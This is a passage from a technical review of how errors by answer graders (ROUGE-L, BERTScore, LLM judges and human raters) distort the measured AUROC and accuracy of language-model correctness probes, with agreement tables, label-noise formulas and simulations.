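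| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.38–0.48 | 0.26–0.29 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

At the threshold used in the bottom row, ROUGE-L marks nearly every full sentence incorrect. A grader that always gives the same label has a kappa of 0 by definition, so the zeros in that row don't mean that ROUGE-L labels answers at random. Santilli and colleagues attribute the zeros to badly chosen thresholds.

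Choosing a better threshold has limited benefit because the best one changes with the dataset. A threshold of 0.1 is far better than 0.3 on TriviaQA but far worse on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's questions are hard for a model of this size, so most of the model's answers are probably wrong, and a loose threshold accepts many wrong answers that happen to share a word with the reference. BERTScore's kappas on the 450 answers were only 0.13 to 0.16, even though Santilli and colleagues chose its threshold of 0.8 because it gave the highest agreement with their raters.

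The LLM judge agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other. A perfect grader would agree with each person more closely than that, because people make mistakes. If everyone's errors are independent and between a third and a half of the answers are right, kappas of about 0.85 between people imply that each set of human labels is wrong on about 4% of answers. A perfect grader would then score about 0.92 against each set, and the judge's average kappa of 0.83 implies that it is wrong on about 4% to 5% of answers. These estimates are rough, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because a misleading reference answer would mislead everyone at once.

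For people, the LLM judge and AlignScore, agreement in the overall column also looks somewhat better than the average of the three datasets. The six kappas between pairs of human label sets average 0.78 on TriviaQA, 0.72 on SimpleQA and 0.82 on NQ-Open, but 0.85 on all 450 answers together, because the datasets differ in difficulty. Two graders who knew only that TriviaQA answers tend to be right and SimpleQA answers wrong would agree more often than the chance rate in the kappa formula. For a probe trained on one dataset, the kappa for that dataset is more relevant than the overall one.

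The figures for single datasets are less precise, however. If two people grade answers to 150 hard questions and each accepts eight, with six in common, they disagree on only four answers, but their kappa is 0.74. A few disputed answers could account for most of the spread on SimpleQA, including the judge's perfect match with one of the four human sets.

The study is limited as evidence about truth because Santilli and colleagues told the raters to decide whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer and to ignore their own knowledge. If a reference is out of date, a careful rater and a careful judge will both reject a true answer, and the kappa between them will be high.

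The human study in *The Illusion of Progress* is smaller and selected its answers differently. Three annotators, all unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, each labelled 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The analysis counted refusals as incorrect. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.799. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.723 for the GPT-4o-mini judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3. The paper doesn't name the statistic used for these last two figures, but they fit Cohen's kappa.

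The paper treats a wrong answer as the thing to detect, so its "precision" is the share of answers rejected by the grader that people also reject, and its "recall" is the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects. In the terms used earlier, these are NPV and specificity. The paper reports rates without counts, but the counts below reproduce all of its figures.

| | ROUGE-L F1 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
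| Wrong answers rejected (of 70) | 67 | 67 |
| Right answers rejected (of 130) | 100 | 24 |
| Specificity | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| NPV | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Sensitivity | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.142 | 0.723 |

The two graders catch the same number of wrong answers but differ in how many right answers they reject. The preprint's discussion of the human study says that ROUGE has high precision and misses many false answers, but the preprint's table shows the opposite, with a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957. The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* as published at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, agrees with the table, describing ROUGE's recall as high and its precision as extremely low.

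The judge also errs mostly by rejecting answers that people consider right. It rejects 24 of these and wrongly accepts three others, so about a quarter of the answers it labels "incorrect" are right according to people. Santilli and colleagues report kappas without counts, so their results don't show whether their judge does the same.

### Why a sample of disputed answers can't give an error rate

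The worrying figure of a quarter applies only to these 200 answers. The researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, to study how ROUGE fails. The main text describes the sample as balanced, while an appendix suggests that every answer was a conflict. They can't all have been conflicts. When two graders give opposite labels, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on a sample of only conflicts would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 135% (48.5% for ROUGE and 86.5% for the judge), which implies that between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers were conflicts.

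Oversampling answers on which the graders conflict makes both graders look less accurate. For example, ROUGE and the judge might conflict on 30% of the answers in a dataset, with ROUGE wrong in 80% of the conflicts and the judge wrong in the other 20%. Both might also be wrong on 5% of the answers where they agree.

| | Error rate on the whole dataset | Error rate on a sample that is half conflicts |
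|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| LLM judge | 9.5% | 12.5% |

A researcher who knew how many answers in the full dataset were conflicts could reweight the sample to recover the left-hand column. *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't do this, and its sample looks unusual. The judge accepted 54.5% of the sampled answers but no more than 39.0% of all Mistral's answers to these questions. The judge's agreement of 0.723 therefore can't be compared with the 0.80 to 0.85 that Santilli and colleagues found for a different judge on randomly drawn answers.

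When the two graders conflict, the sample shows that the judge is the more trustworthy one. The counts imply that people sided with it in at least 79% of the conflicts, however many there were.

The paper also uses AUROC, which needs no threshold, to evaluate ROUGE and four other metrics against the judge's labels. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE scored highest for both answering models, at 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. BERTScore reached 0.769 and 0.730. So ROUGE ranks answers fairly well on these datasets, and much of the error comes from turning its scores into yes-or-no labels at a fixed threshold.

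### LLM judges against strict string matching

String matching can agree closely with an LLM judge when the answers have a fixed form. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) study whether a model corrects a wrong answer once it has seen better evidence. They instructed models to end each response with a line beginning "Exact answer:" and applied a strict matcher to that line. To check their graders, they had two LLM judges, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, relabel 1,770 of these responses as correct, a repeat of the earlier wrong answer, or anything else.

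| | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the matcher, all 1,770 | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Kappa, all 1,770 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Agreement, 1,515 responses the matcher could parse | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Kappa, 1,515 responses the matcher could parse | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The matcher couldn't parse 255 responses (14%), and these account for over half of each judge's disagreements with it. In a typical case, the model had put its answer line in bold type, which the judges could read but the matcher couldn't. In most of the other disagreements, the matcher rejected a right answer because the model had worded it differently or added words. In a separate review of 12 answers that a strict matcher had marked wrong, Pagadala and colleagues found six that gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students" where the list of accepted answers had only "115".

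These examples favour the judges, but nobody labelled the 1,770 responses by hand, so we don't know how often each side was right. Pagadala and colleagues note that the judges accepted a few paraphrases that a strict reader might reject. The two judges also agreed closely with each other on a different set of responses (94.4%, with a kappa of 0.92). This would be better evidence of their accuracy if their errors were independent, but two language models can easily make the same mistake, which counts as agreement.

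The kappa of 0.94 reflects the format of the responses as much as the quality of the matcher. Santilli and colleagues asked for a sentence instead of a labelled answer line, and in that format ROUGE-L at a common setting had a kappa of 0 with human grades.

### When the benchmark's labels are wrong

Everything so far treats the human label or the reference answer as the standard. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when that standard has errors. The many judges it compares include JEV, a low-cost commercial judge that outputs only a probability for each label, and GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive reasoning model. One test uses HaluEval, a benchmark in which each item has a question, evidence and an answer labeled as correct or hallucinated.

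On the 3,000 HaluEval answers, JEV matched 87.3% of the benchmark's labels and GPT-6 matched 88.4%. In a subset of 240 answers, Li and colleagues then re-examined every answer where either judge's label differed from the benchmark's. One team member did this without seeing the original labels or the judges' outputs.

| 240 HaluEval answers | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the benchmark's labels | 30 | 32 |
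| Errors by the corrected labels | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy by the benchmark's labels | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy by the corrected labels | 95.8% | 98.3% |

JEV matches two more of the original labels than GPT-6 does, but GPT-6 matches more of the corrected labels, by 2.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.0). Both judges contradicted the benchmark's label on 26 answers, and the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label on 24 of them. The judges gave different labels to ten other answers, and the human reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on eight of those. These counts imply that at least 28 of the 240 labels changed, or about 12%.

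The judges' order also reversed on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a judge's probabilities and the labels, averaged over answers, so lower is better. On all 3,000 answers with the original labels, JEV scored 0.196 and GPT-6 scored 0.213. On the 240 with corrected labels, JEV scored 0.062 and GPT-6 scored 0.032. The sets of answers also differ, so the correction may not explain the whole change.

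The corrected accuracies are probably a little too high. The reviewer checked answers on which a judge had contradicted the benchmark, plus 20 controls from this and two other benchmarks. If both judges had agreed with a wrong label, the error would almost certainly have remained, and both would still have been scored as correct.

Correcting the labels doesn't always change a comparison this much. On JudgeBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a difficult problem, GPT-6 led JEV by 14.6 points with the original labels and by 16.0 with the human labels. Label errors matter most when the difference between two graders is small, and the difference between two probes can be just as small.

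People may also defer to a model whose reasoning they can read. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators reviewed summaries on which the benchmark's human labels conflicted with the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini. The adjudicators could see the models' reasons and the passages they had flagged, and frequently sided with the models over the original labels. The models may have flagged real errors that a single annotator had missed, but persuasive explanations could also have swayed the adjudicators. Li and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding the judges' outputs. The adjudicators' agreement was between 83% and 87%, but raw agreement in that range can correspond to a high or low kappa, as the tables at the start of this section show.

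### Graders with the same kappa can affect a probe differently

An agreement study estimates how often a grader errs on one set of answers. A probe's measured accuracy also depends on which answers the grader gets wrong.

The judge with a kappa of 0.80 accepts 90 of the 515 wrong answers. If half of the 515 are long, those 90 could be split evenly between long and short answers, or all 90 could be long because the judge is more lenient with verbose answers. The two-by-two table and kappa would be the same in both cases. But in the second case, the label "correct" depends partly on length, so a probe could use length as a shortcut, just as it could use truncation. The same is true of any other property that both the grader and the probe respond to, such as a confident tone.

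To detect this, a researcher has to break the errors down by the property in question. For length, Santilli and colleagues plotted each grader's score against the number of characters in the answer, with points coloured by the human verdict. ROUGE-L F1 fell with length even for right answers, as its formula predicts. AlignScore and the LLM judge separated right from wrong answers about equally well at every length. But the plots go up to only about 250 characters and include only answers on which all four human labels agreed. That excludes the ambiguous answers, where something like length or tone is most likely to affect an LLM judge's verdict.

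## What grading errors do to a probe's score: the mathematics

Grading errors that are unrelated to the probe's score pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5 by an amount that a short formula can calculate. If the grader and the probe are both influenced by something else, such as length, the measured AUROC can be too low, too high or, by coincidence, about right.

### Errors unrelated to the probe's score

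Grading errors are independent if they are unrelated to the probe's score among right answers and, separately, among wrong answers. For example, a grader might reject 5% of right answers, whether the probe scored them 0.99 or 0.60.

To measure AUROC, a researcher compares pairs of answers, one graded correct and one graded incorrect. Because the grader makes mistakes, one or both grades in a pair may be wrong. Santilli and colleagues work through the four possibilities in an appendix. In the table, $A$ is the probe's true AUROC. The last column uses the grader described earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, on a set of answers where half are right. Its PPV is 0.905 and its NPV is 0.947.

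| Answer graded correct | Answer graded incorrect | Chance that the probe scores the first one higher | Share of pairs | Share with this grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | $A$ | PPV × NPV | 85.7% |
| right | right | 0.5 | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 4.8% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5 | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 9.0% |
| wrong | right | $1 - A$ | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | 0.5% |

The two values of 0.5 follow from the grader's mistakes being independent of the probe's scores. If both answers are right and the grader marks one wrong, either is equally likely to score higher. In the last row, the grader mislabels both answers, so the probe gets credit only when it ranks the pair wrongly.

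Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the results gives the measured AUROC, $\hat{A}$. Santilli and colleagues leave it as a sum of four terms, but it simplifies to

$$\hat{A} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

So independent errors multiply the distance between a probe's AUROC and 0.5 by a fixed factor, which is 0.852 for the grader in the table. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 is 0.35 above chance, so its measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.852, or about 0.80.

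Santilli and colleagues describe the measured AUROC in this case as "noisy but unbiased" in their main text but as "biased toward 0.5" in their appendix. The appendix's description matches the formula. The main text is right only in the sense that independent errors don't favour one method over another.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved this formula for label errors in general before correctness probes existed. Their 2015 paper, *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, writes $\alpha$ for 1 − PPV and $\beta$ for 1 − NPV. They first showed that label errors pull balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two classes, towards 0.5 by the same factor as in the formula. They then averaged over cut-offs to get the AUROC result.

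### The same grader on harder questions

Santilli and colleagues describe the terms of their formula as constant properties of the grader. They are constant across the probes that a researcher compares on one set of answers, but PPV and NPV change with the share of answers that are right. If $\pi$ is that share and $q$ is the share that the grader marks correct, the factor is

$$\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1).$$

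The table keeps sensitivity at 0.95 and specificity at 0.90 and changes only the share of right answers.

| Answers that are right | PPV | NPV | Factor | Measured AUROC if the true value is 0.85 | Measured AUROC of a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.988 | 0.667 | 0.655 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.957 | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.852 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.803 | 0.977 | 0.780 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
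| 10% | 0.514 | 0.994 | 0.507 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.333 | 0.997 | 0.330 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

When only 10% of answers are right, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 has a measured AUROC of 0.68, because almost half of the answers graded correct are wrong (the drop in PPV described earlier). A researcher who moved this probe from medium to hard questions might conclude that it had stopped working, even though its true AUROC hadn't changed.

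The factor equals the grader's Cohen's kappa against the truth when the grader marks the same share of answers correct as are really correct. In the earlier example of hard questions, a person and an LLM judge accepted equally many answers and had a kappa of 0.23. If the person is always right and the judge's errors are independent, a true AUROC of 0.85 shrinks to a measured 0.58, even though the two agree on 90% of answers. When the two shares differ, kappa only roughly approximates the factor. The grader in the table has a kappa of 0.62 when a tenth of the answers are right, but the factor is 0.507.

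Because the factor is the same for every probe tested on the same graded answers, independent errors don't change which probe has the higher expected AUROC, as long as PPV and NPV add up to more than 1. But they shrink the gap between probes. If two probes have true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80, their measured AUROCs would differ by 0.043 when half of the answers are right and by 0.025 when a tenth are. Santilli and colleagues note that sampling variation can still change the order, and a smaller gap makes this more likely.

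### Accuracy under independent errors

For accuracy, the simplest case is a grader that mislabels the same share $e$ of right and wrong answers. If the probe's true accuracy is $a$, its prediction matches the graded label when both are right about the answer or both are wrong about it:

$$\hat{a} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If 10% of the grades are wrong, a probe with a true accuracy of 85% has a measured accuracy of (0.85 × 0.9) + (0.15 × 0.1) = 0.78, or 78%. A perfect probe has a measured accuracy of 90%.

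If the grader mislabels right and wrong answers at different rates, independent errors can reverse which of two probes has the higher accuracy, but not which has the higher AUROC. Suppose half of the answers are right, and a strict grader rejects 20% of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one. Probe A tends to predict "correct", and probe B tends to predict "incorrect".

| | Probe A | Probe B |
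|---|---|---|
| Right answers it classifies correctly | 95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers it classifies correctly | 75% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 76.0% | 79.1% |
| Measured balanced accuracy | 79.2% | 77.9% |

Probe A is more accurate, but probe B agrees with the strict grader more often because B, like the grader, rejects many right answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracies on the two classes, still ranks A above B. Menon and colleagues proved that balanced error is essentially the only measure of this type that a researcher can optimise on corrupted labels without knowing anything about the corruption.

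### Errors that depend on something the probe also reads

The calculations above don't hold if the grader's mistakes are mainly on answers with a property that also affects the probe's score. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are short and half are long, and half of each group are right, so length contains no information about correctness. A grader rejects 40% of the long right answers and labels every other answer correctly.

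| | Graded correct | Graded incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Long | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Suppose a probe detects only length and scores every short answer above every long one. Its true AUROC is 0.50. Its measured AUROC is the probability that a random answer graded correct scores higher than a random answer graded incorrect, with ties counted as half. The answer graded correct is short and the other is long with probability 250/400 × 350/600, or 0.365. Both are short or both are long, which makes a tie, with probability 0.479. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.365 + 0.479/2, or 0.60.

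The grader in this example is wrong on 100 answers, and its kappa against the truth is 0.80. A probe that preferred long answers would have a measured AUROC of 0.40, although its true AUROC is also 0.50. If a probe detected correctness and its score was unrelated to length, its measured AUROC would be a sixth closer to 0.5 than its true AUROC, because the grader's PPV is 1 and its NPV is 0.833. Such a probe would need a true AUROC of 0.625 to match the measured score of the length detector that prefers short answers.

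Santilli and colleagues conclude that measured AUROC exceeds true AUROC whenever the grader tends to mark answers correct because of something that also makes the probe confident. Their inequality proves slightly less than this. It shows that the measured value is higher than it would be with independent errors, which is already below the truth for any probe better than chance. Let $C$ be the amount that the shared dependence adds to the value given by the formula for independent errors. Then

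$$\hat{A} - A = C - (2 - \text{PPV} - \text{NPV})\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

For a probe better than chance, the measured AUROC is too high only if $C$ is larger than the second term, and too low if $C$ is smaller. It is always too low if $C$ is negative, which happens when the grader tends to reject answers that the probe scores highly.

The same 1,000 answers can show how the two effects balance. Suppose the activations contain a yes-or-no signal that matches true correctness equally often for short and long answers. One probe uses only this signal. A second probe also uses it, but ranks the shorter answer higher when two answers have the same signal. Since length doesn't help predict correctness, the two probes have the same true AUROC.

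| Answers on which the signal is right | True AUROC of both probes | Measured AUROC, signal only | Measured AUROC, signal and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.677 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.802 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.833 | 0.885 |

The probe's use of answer length adds 0.052 to its measured AUROC in every row, while the loss from grading errors grows with the quality of its signal. The two effects cancel at a true AUROC of about 0.81. Weak probes are therefore the most prone to inflated scores, because they are already close to 0.5 and have little to lose. In the third row, the measured value of 0.802 is almost exactly right, but only because the probe has the same bias against long answers as the grader.

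Length is the most obvious property that affects both real graders and real detectors. Santilli and colleagues suggest others, such as uncommon words, which could lower the confidence an uncertainty method assigns to an answer and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn that using the same language model as the judge and as part of the detection method would probably make their errors correlated.

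### A simulation in which wrong labels reverse a result

Shared dependence can also reverse the result of a comparison. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) studies residualization, a common correction for automatic quality scores. It estimates how much of a score is predictable from surface features, such as length, and subtracts that part. The researcher can then compare the AUROCs of the original and adjusted scores.

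Weon and Kang simulated a case in which the correction lowers AUROC. Quality and the surface feature were strongly correlated, so subtracting the feature's contribution removed much of the information about quality, and AUROC fell by 0.191. They then corrupted about 20% of the labels in four ways and measured the change in AUROC again.

| Which labels were wrong | Measured change in AUROC |
|---|---|
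| None | −0.191 |
| Random labels, at the same rate in both classes | −0.115 |
| Random labels, at different rates in the two classes | −0.136 |
| Labels chosen according to the original score | −0.227 |
| Mainly labels that agreed with the surface feature | +0.087 |

The formula for independent errors predicts the second row. With equally many right and wrong items and 20% of labels wrong, PPV and NPV are both 0.8, so the factor is 0.6, and 0.6 × −0.191 is −0.115. Errors linked to the original score made the correction look more harmful than it was, while errors linked to the surface feature made it look helpful.

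Weon and Kang describe the errors in the last row as typical of labelling that relied on the surface feature, which seems backwards. Reversing labels that agree with a feature makes the labels follow it less closely, and in the simulation the surface features afterwards predicted the labels no better than chance (AUROC 0.491). These errors are closer to those of a grader that penalises the feature, like the one that rejects long answers. Their mirrored simulation models the grader that relies on the feature, and there the correction really helps. With 45% of labels wrong at random, the measured change was slightly positive (+0.014). It fell to −0.005 when a quarter of those errors were on labels that disagreed with the feature, and to as low as −0.065 with larger shares.

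These artificial data were built to show that a reversal is possible, so they don't indicate how often one happens. In the first case, Weon and Kang's full auditing procedure would have stopped before the misleading comparison, because it continues only if the surface features predict the labels. But a researcher who compared only the two AUROCs would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### How far a given number of wrong labels can move AUROC

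A researcher may know roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calculates the consequences for data with equal numbers of right and wrong items, to determine how much a benchmark gains from having no label errors. The paper's own benchmark consists of generated tasks, such as matrix multiplication, for which a program supplies the only acceptable output in advance.

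With $e$ wrong labels among $N$ items, their results for the size of the shift in AUROC are

$$\text{average shift} \approx \frac{e}{N}\,|2A - 1|, \qquad \text{largest shift} \le \frac{2e}{N}.$$

The average formula assumes that grading errors are random. If they affect both classes equally, a share $e/N$ of each graded class is wrong, so PPV and NPV are both $1 - e/N$ and the factor is $1 - 2e/N$. Measured AUROC then moves toward 0.5 by $2e/N$ times its distance from 0.5, which is the left-hand expression in the earlier formula. For example, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90 when 10% of the labels are wrong. Amit and colleagues simulated detectors with true AUROCs from 0.5 to 1.0 and label error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the results matched the average formula.

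The largest shift from a single error comes when the grader mislabels a right answer that the probe ranks above every wrong answer. That answer wins all of its comparisons, which make up $2/N$ of the total, and the error removes those wins. Each further error of this kind lowers the measured AUROC by about the same amount. Errors can also raise the measured AUROC, for example when the grader rejects the right answers that the probe ranked lowest.

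With 50 wrong labels among 1,000 and a true AUROC of 0.85, the average shift is 0.035, which gives a measured value of about 0.815. In the worst case, the same 50 errors could produce anything from about 0.75 to about 0.95, a range much wider than the 0.03 advantage commonly claimed for one probe over another. The length detector has a true AUROC of 0.50, so the average formula predicts no shift. The grader had 100 wrong labels, which puts the upper bound at 0.20. The actual shift was 0.10, halfway between the two.

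Both expressions require balanced data. With 100 right answers among 1,000, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 makes 95 errors. For a true AUROC of 0.85, the balanced formula gives a measured AUROC of about 0.78, but the correct figure is 0.68. The worst case is also more severe, because a single mislabelled right answer can move AUROC by about 1/100, compared with 1/500 when the data are balanced.

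### Wrong labels in the training data

Errors in the training labels change the probe itself, not just its reported score as errors in the test labels do. Whether training errors damage the probe again depends on what they are related to.

The favourable case is the one studied by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For a grader, this means that it has one sensitivity and one specificity, which apply to every answer regardless of its length, style or topic. Let $\eta(h)$ be the probability that an answer with activations $h$ is right. The probability that the grader marks it correct is then

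$$\tilde{\eta}(h) = (1 - \text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\eta(h).$$

This is a straight line, and it slopes upwards if the grader is better than chance. An answer more likely to be right is then also more likely to be labelled "correct". A probe that learned $\tilde{\eta}$ perfectly would therefore rank answers in the same order as one that learned $\eta$ perfectly, so it would have the same true AUROC. Menon and colleagues prove this for a wider class of label errors.

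Grading errors do move the cut-off. Suppose a strict grader accepts 60% of right answers and no wrong ones. Then $\tilde{\eta} = 0.6\,\eta$, and a probe with the usual cut-off of 0.5 predicts "correct" only for answers with at least an 83% chance of being right. If the grader accepted only 40% of right answers, the probe's output would never exceed 0.4, so it would label every answer incorrect while still ranking them just as well. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the shift is tiny, with a cut-off of 0.5 on the probe's output corresponding to a true probability of 0.47.

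These results apply to a probe that can learn $\tilde{\eta}$ accurately, which Menon and colleagues describe as having "a suitably rich function class". A logistic regression may not meet this condition. Its output approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes, but with the grader just mentioned, the probability of a "correct" label stays between 0.10 and 0.95. So even if a logistic curve fits the true labels exactly, none fits the graded labels exactly. The weights fitted to graded labels may therefore point in a somewhat different direction from the weights that true labels would give.

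Natarajan and colleagues offer two remedies. The first rewrites the loss, the penalty that training minimises, so that its average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on true labels. The second weights the classes differently. If the grader is strict, an answer marked incorrect may well be right, so training should penalise mistakes on those answers less. With sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 1, the weights are 0.7 for answers graded correct and 0.3 for answers graded incorrect. On synthetic data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy on true labels although 40% of the training labels were wrong. However, their guarantee for class weighting depends on whether the chosen type of classifier can come close to the best possible one.

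Noisy labels also make learning less efficient. Menon and colleagues' bound on how far a trained scorer's AUROC can fall below the best possible contains the factor 1/(PPV + NPV − 1). For the same quality of fit to the noisy labels, the bound is 1.17 times as large with the earlier grader on balanced data, and about twice as large when only a tenth of the answers are right. Label noise matters for probes because they often have thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples, so they can fit individual wrong labels. A researcher can compensate with more training answers.

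### When the probe learns the grader's habits

More data doesn't help if the grader's error rates vary with something that the activations encode. Sensitivity and specificity in the formula for $\tilde{\eta}$ then depend on $h$, and the order of the answers can change. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss to this case. The correction depends on the example as well as its score, so a researcher would have to know the error rates for each kind of answer.

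Without a correction, the grader that rejects 40% of right answers if they are long can cause a probe to rank answers in the wrong order. For short answers, the probability of being labeled "correct" equals the probability of being right. For long answers, it is 0.6 times the probability of being right. A long answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore has a 48% chance of being labeled "correct", so a probe trained on these labels should rank it below a short answer with a 50% chance of being right.

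Suppose the activations encode each answer's length and contain a signal that matches true correctness on 60% of answers. The probe would learn these probabilities.

| | Probability of being right | Probability of being graded correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short, signal says right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Short, signal says wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Long, signal says right | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Long, signal says wrong | 0.40 | 0.24 |

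A probe that follows the right-hand column ranks every short answer above every long one and uses the signal only to separate answers of the same length. A logistic regression on length and the signal produces the same ranking. The next table compares this probe with one that uses only the signal.

| Probe | True AUROC | Measured AUROC with this grader |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the signal | 0.60 | 0.58 |
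| Trained on the grader's labels | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training on the grader's labels made the probe worse at detecting right answers, and testing on them inflated its score. With accurate test labels, the score would be the lower value of 0.55. With labels from another grader that also rejects long answers, the score would still be high, so using different graders for training and testing helps only if they don't share a bias.

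A probe can learn a grader's bias only if the activations contain information about the property the bias depends on. If the activations are unrelated to answer length, given true correctness, the grader's errors on long answers act like random noise for that probe. In Santilli and colleagues' experiments, a probe's scores were strongly related to answer length when it was trained on ROUGE-L labels, but not when it was trained on an LLM judge's labels.

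## Re-grading experiments: the same answers under different graders

Researchers measure a grader's effect directly by saving a set of answers and each detector's scores, then relabeling the answers with a different grader. (A detector is any method, such as a probe, that scores answers by how likely they are to be right.) Only the labels change, so any change in AUROC must come from the labels.

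Re-grading can show that a result depends on the grader, but not which grader is right. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.85 with one grader and 0.58 with another, at least one figure is wrong. Deciding which to trust requires outside evidence, such as the human ratings described earlier. An AUROC that stays the same could also be wrong, because both graders may make the same mistakes.

### Two probes that differ only in their training labels

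In the experiment most relevant to probes, Santilli and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to the same kind of activations, one using labels from an LLM judge and the other using labels from ROUGE-L. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the answers, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The table also includes sequence probability, the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer.

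| Correlation with | Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | Probe trained on judge labels | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| ROUGE-L F1 label, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| AlignScore label | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| LLM judge label | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The negative values in the first row mean that longer answers get lower confidence. (The paper's text defines the scores as uncertainty, which would reverse the signs, but the scores in its figure rise with correctness.)

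The two probes' scores have a correlation of only 0.1. The scores of the probe trained on ROUGE-L labels have a correlation of 0.7 with sequence probability, although only the probe uses activations as input. That probe seems to have learned mainly to recognise short answers.

If half of the answers are right, a correlation of 0.4 with a yes-or-no label corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73, and a correlation of 0.1 to about 0.56. So when the LLM judge supplies the test labels, the ROUGE-trained probe is barely better than guessing. The other probe gets far more information about correctness from the activations, but a researcher who had only the ROUGE-trained probe might conclude that they contain almost none.

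The paper defines the ROUGE training label as an F1 score above 0.5 in its figures, but as recall with a threshold of 0.5 in an appendix. F1 fits the results better, because recall ignores extra words in an answer, so training on it wouldn't easily make a probe prefer short answers. But few full-sentence answers pass an F1 threshold of 0.5, so this probe may also have had very few "correct" examples to learn from.

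### How a new grader reorders the methods

Santilli and colleagues also compared eight methods, including the two probes, on four datasets and four models. They added two baselines that count the tokens or characters in an answer. They plotted the average AUROCs for all eleven sets of labels without printing the values, but the order of the methods clearly changes with the labels. The length baselines are competitive with the eight methods when the labels come from word overlap or embedding similarity, but rank last when they come from the LLM judge or AlignScore.

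Sequence probability changes rank for a similar reason. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.59 for a five-token answer and 0.21 for a fifteen-token answer. ROUGE-L F1 also falls with length, so the two scores often agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this explains why sequence probability ranked so well in an earlier benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues (2023).

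The three graders that agreed most with human judgments (the LLM judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) ranked the methods similarly, though the AUROC values differed. Small, mostly independent errors would produce this pattern.

But length is sometimes a useful signal. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared fourteen methods, including answer length, on question-answering datasets. When they averaged AUROC over several LLM judges, length was among the top three methods in 31% of the settings. They suggest that a model that doesn't know the answer may write a longer response with less information in it. *The Illusion of Progress* likewise reports that the average and spread of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy, a well-known method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning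 and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

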